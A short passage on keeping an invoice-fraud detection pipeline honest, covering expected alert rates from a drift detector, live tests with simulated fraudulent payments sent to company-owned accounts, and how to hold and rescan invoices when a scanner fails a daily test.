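A lack of alerts suggests a fault only if the component normally raises some. If the drift detector flags 1% of honest sessions and the company runs 200 such sessions a day, the chance of three days without an alert is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, assuming independent errors. Staff should therefore investigate well before a full week passes without one. The confirmation gate may go weeks without blocking a payment even when it works, so staff can confirm that it still works only by submitting a simulated fraudulent payment.

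The false account in a live test should belong to the company, so that it loses no money if the pipeline misses the fraud. Staff should change the account number and the wording of the email each day. Otherwise a component might recognize yesterday's test but miss a new fraud of the same kind. The event record should mark these sessions as tests, with the mark hidden from both the components and the clerks, and staff should leave the sessions out of the company's fraud statistics.

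If the scanner passes Wednesday's test and fails Thursday's, staff should hold payment on all invoices emailed since Wednesday's test, repair the scanner and scan those emails again. With payment terms of 30 days, they can usually finish before any payment goes out.
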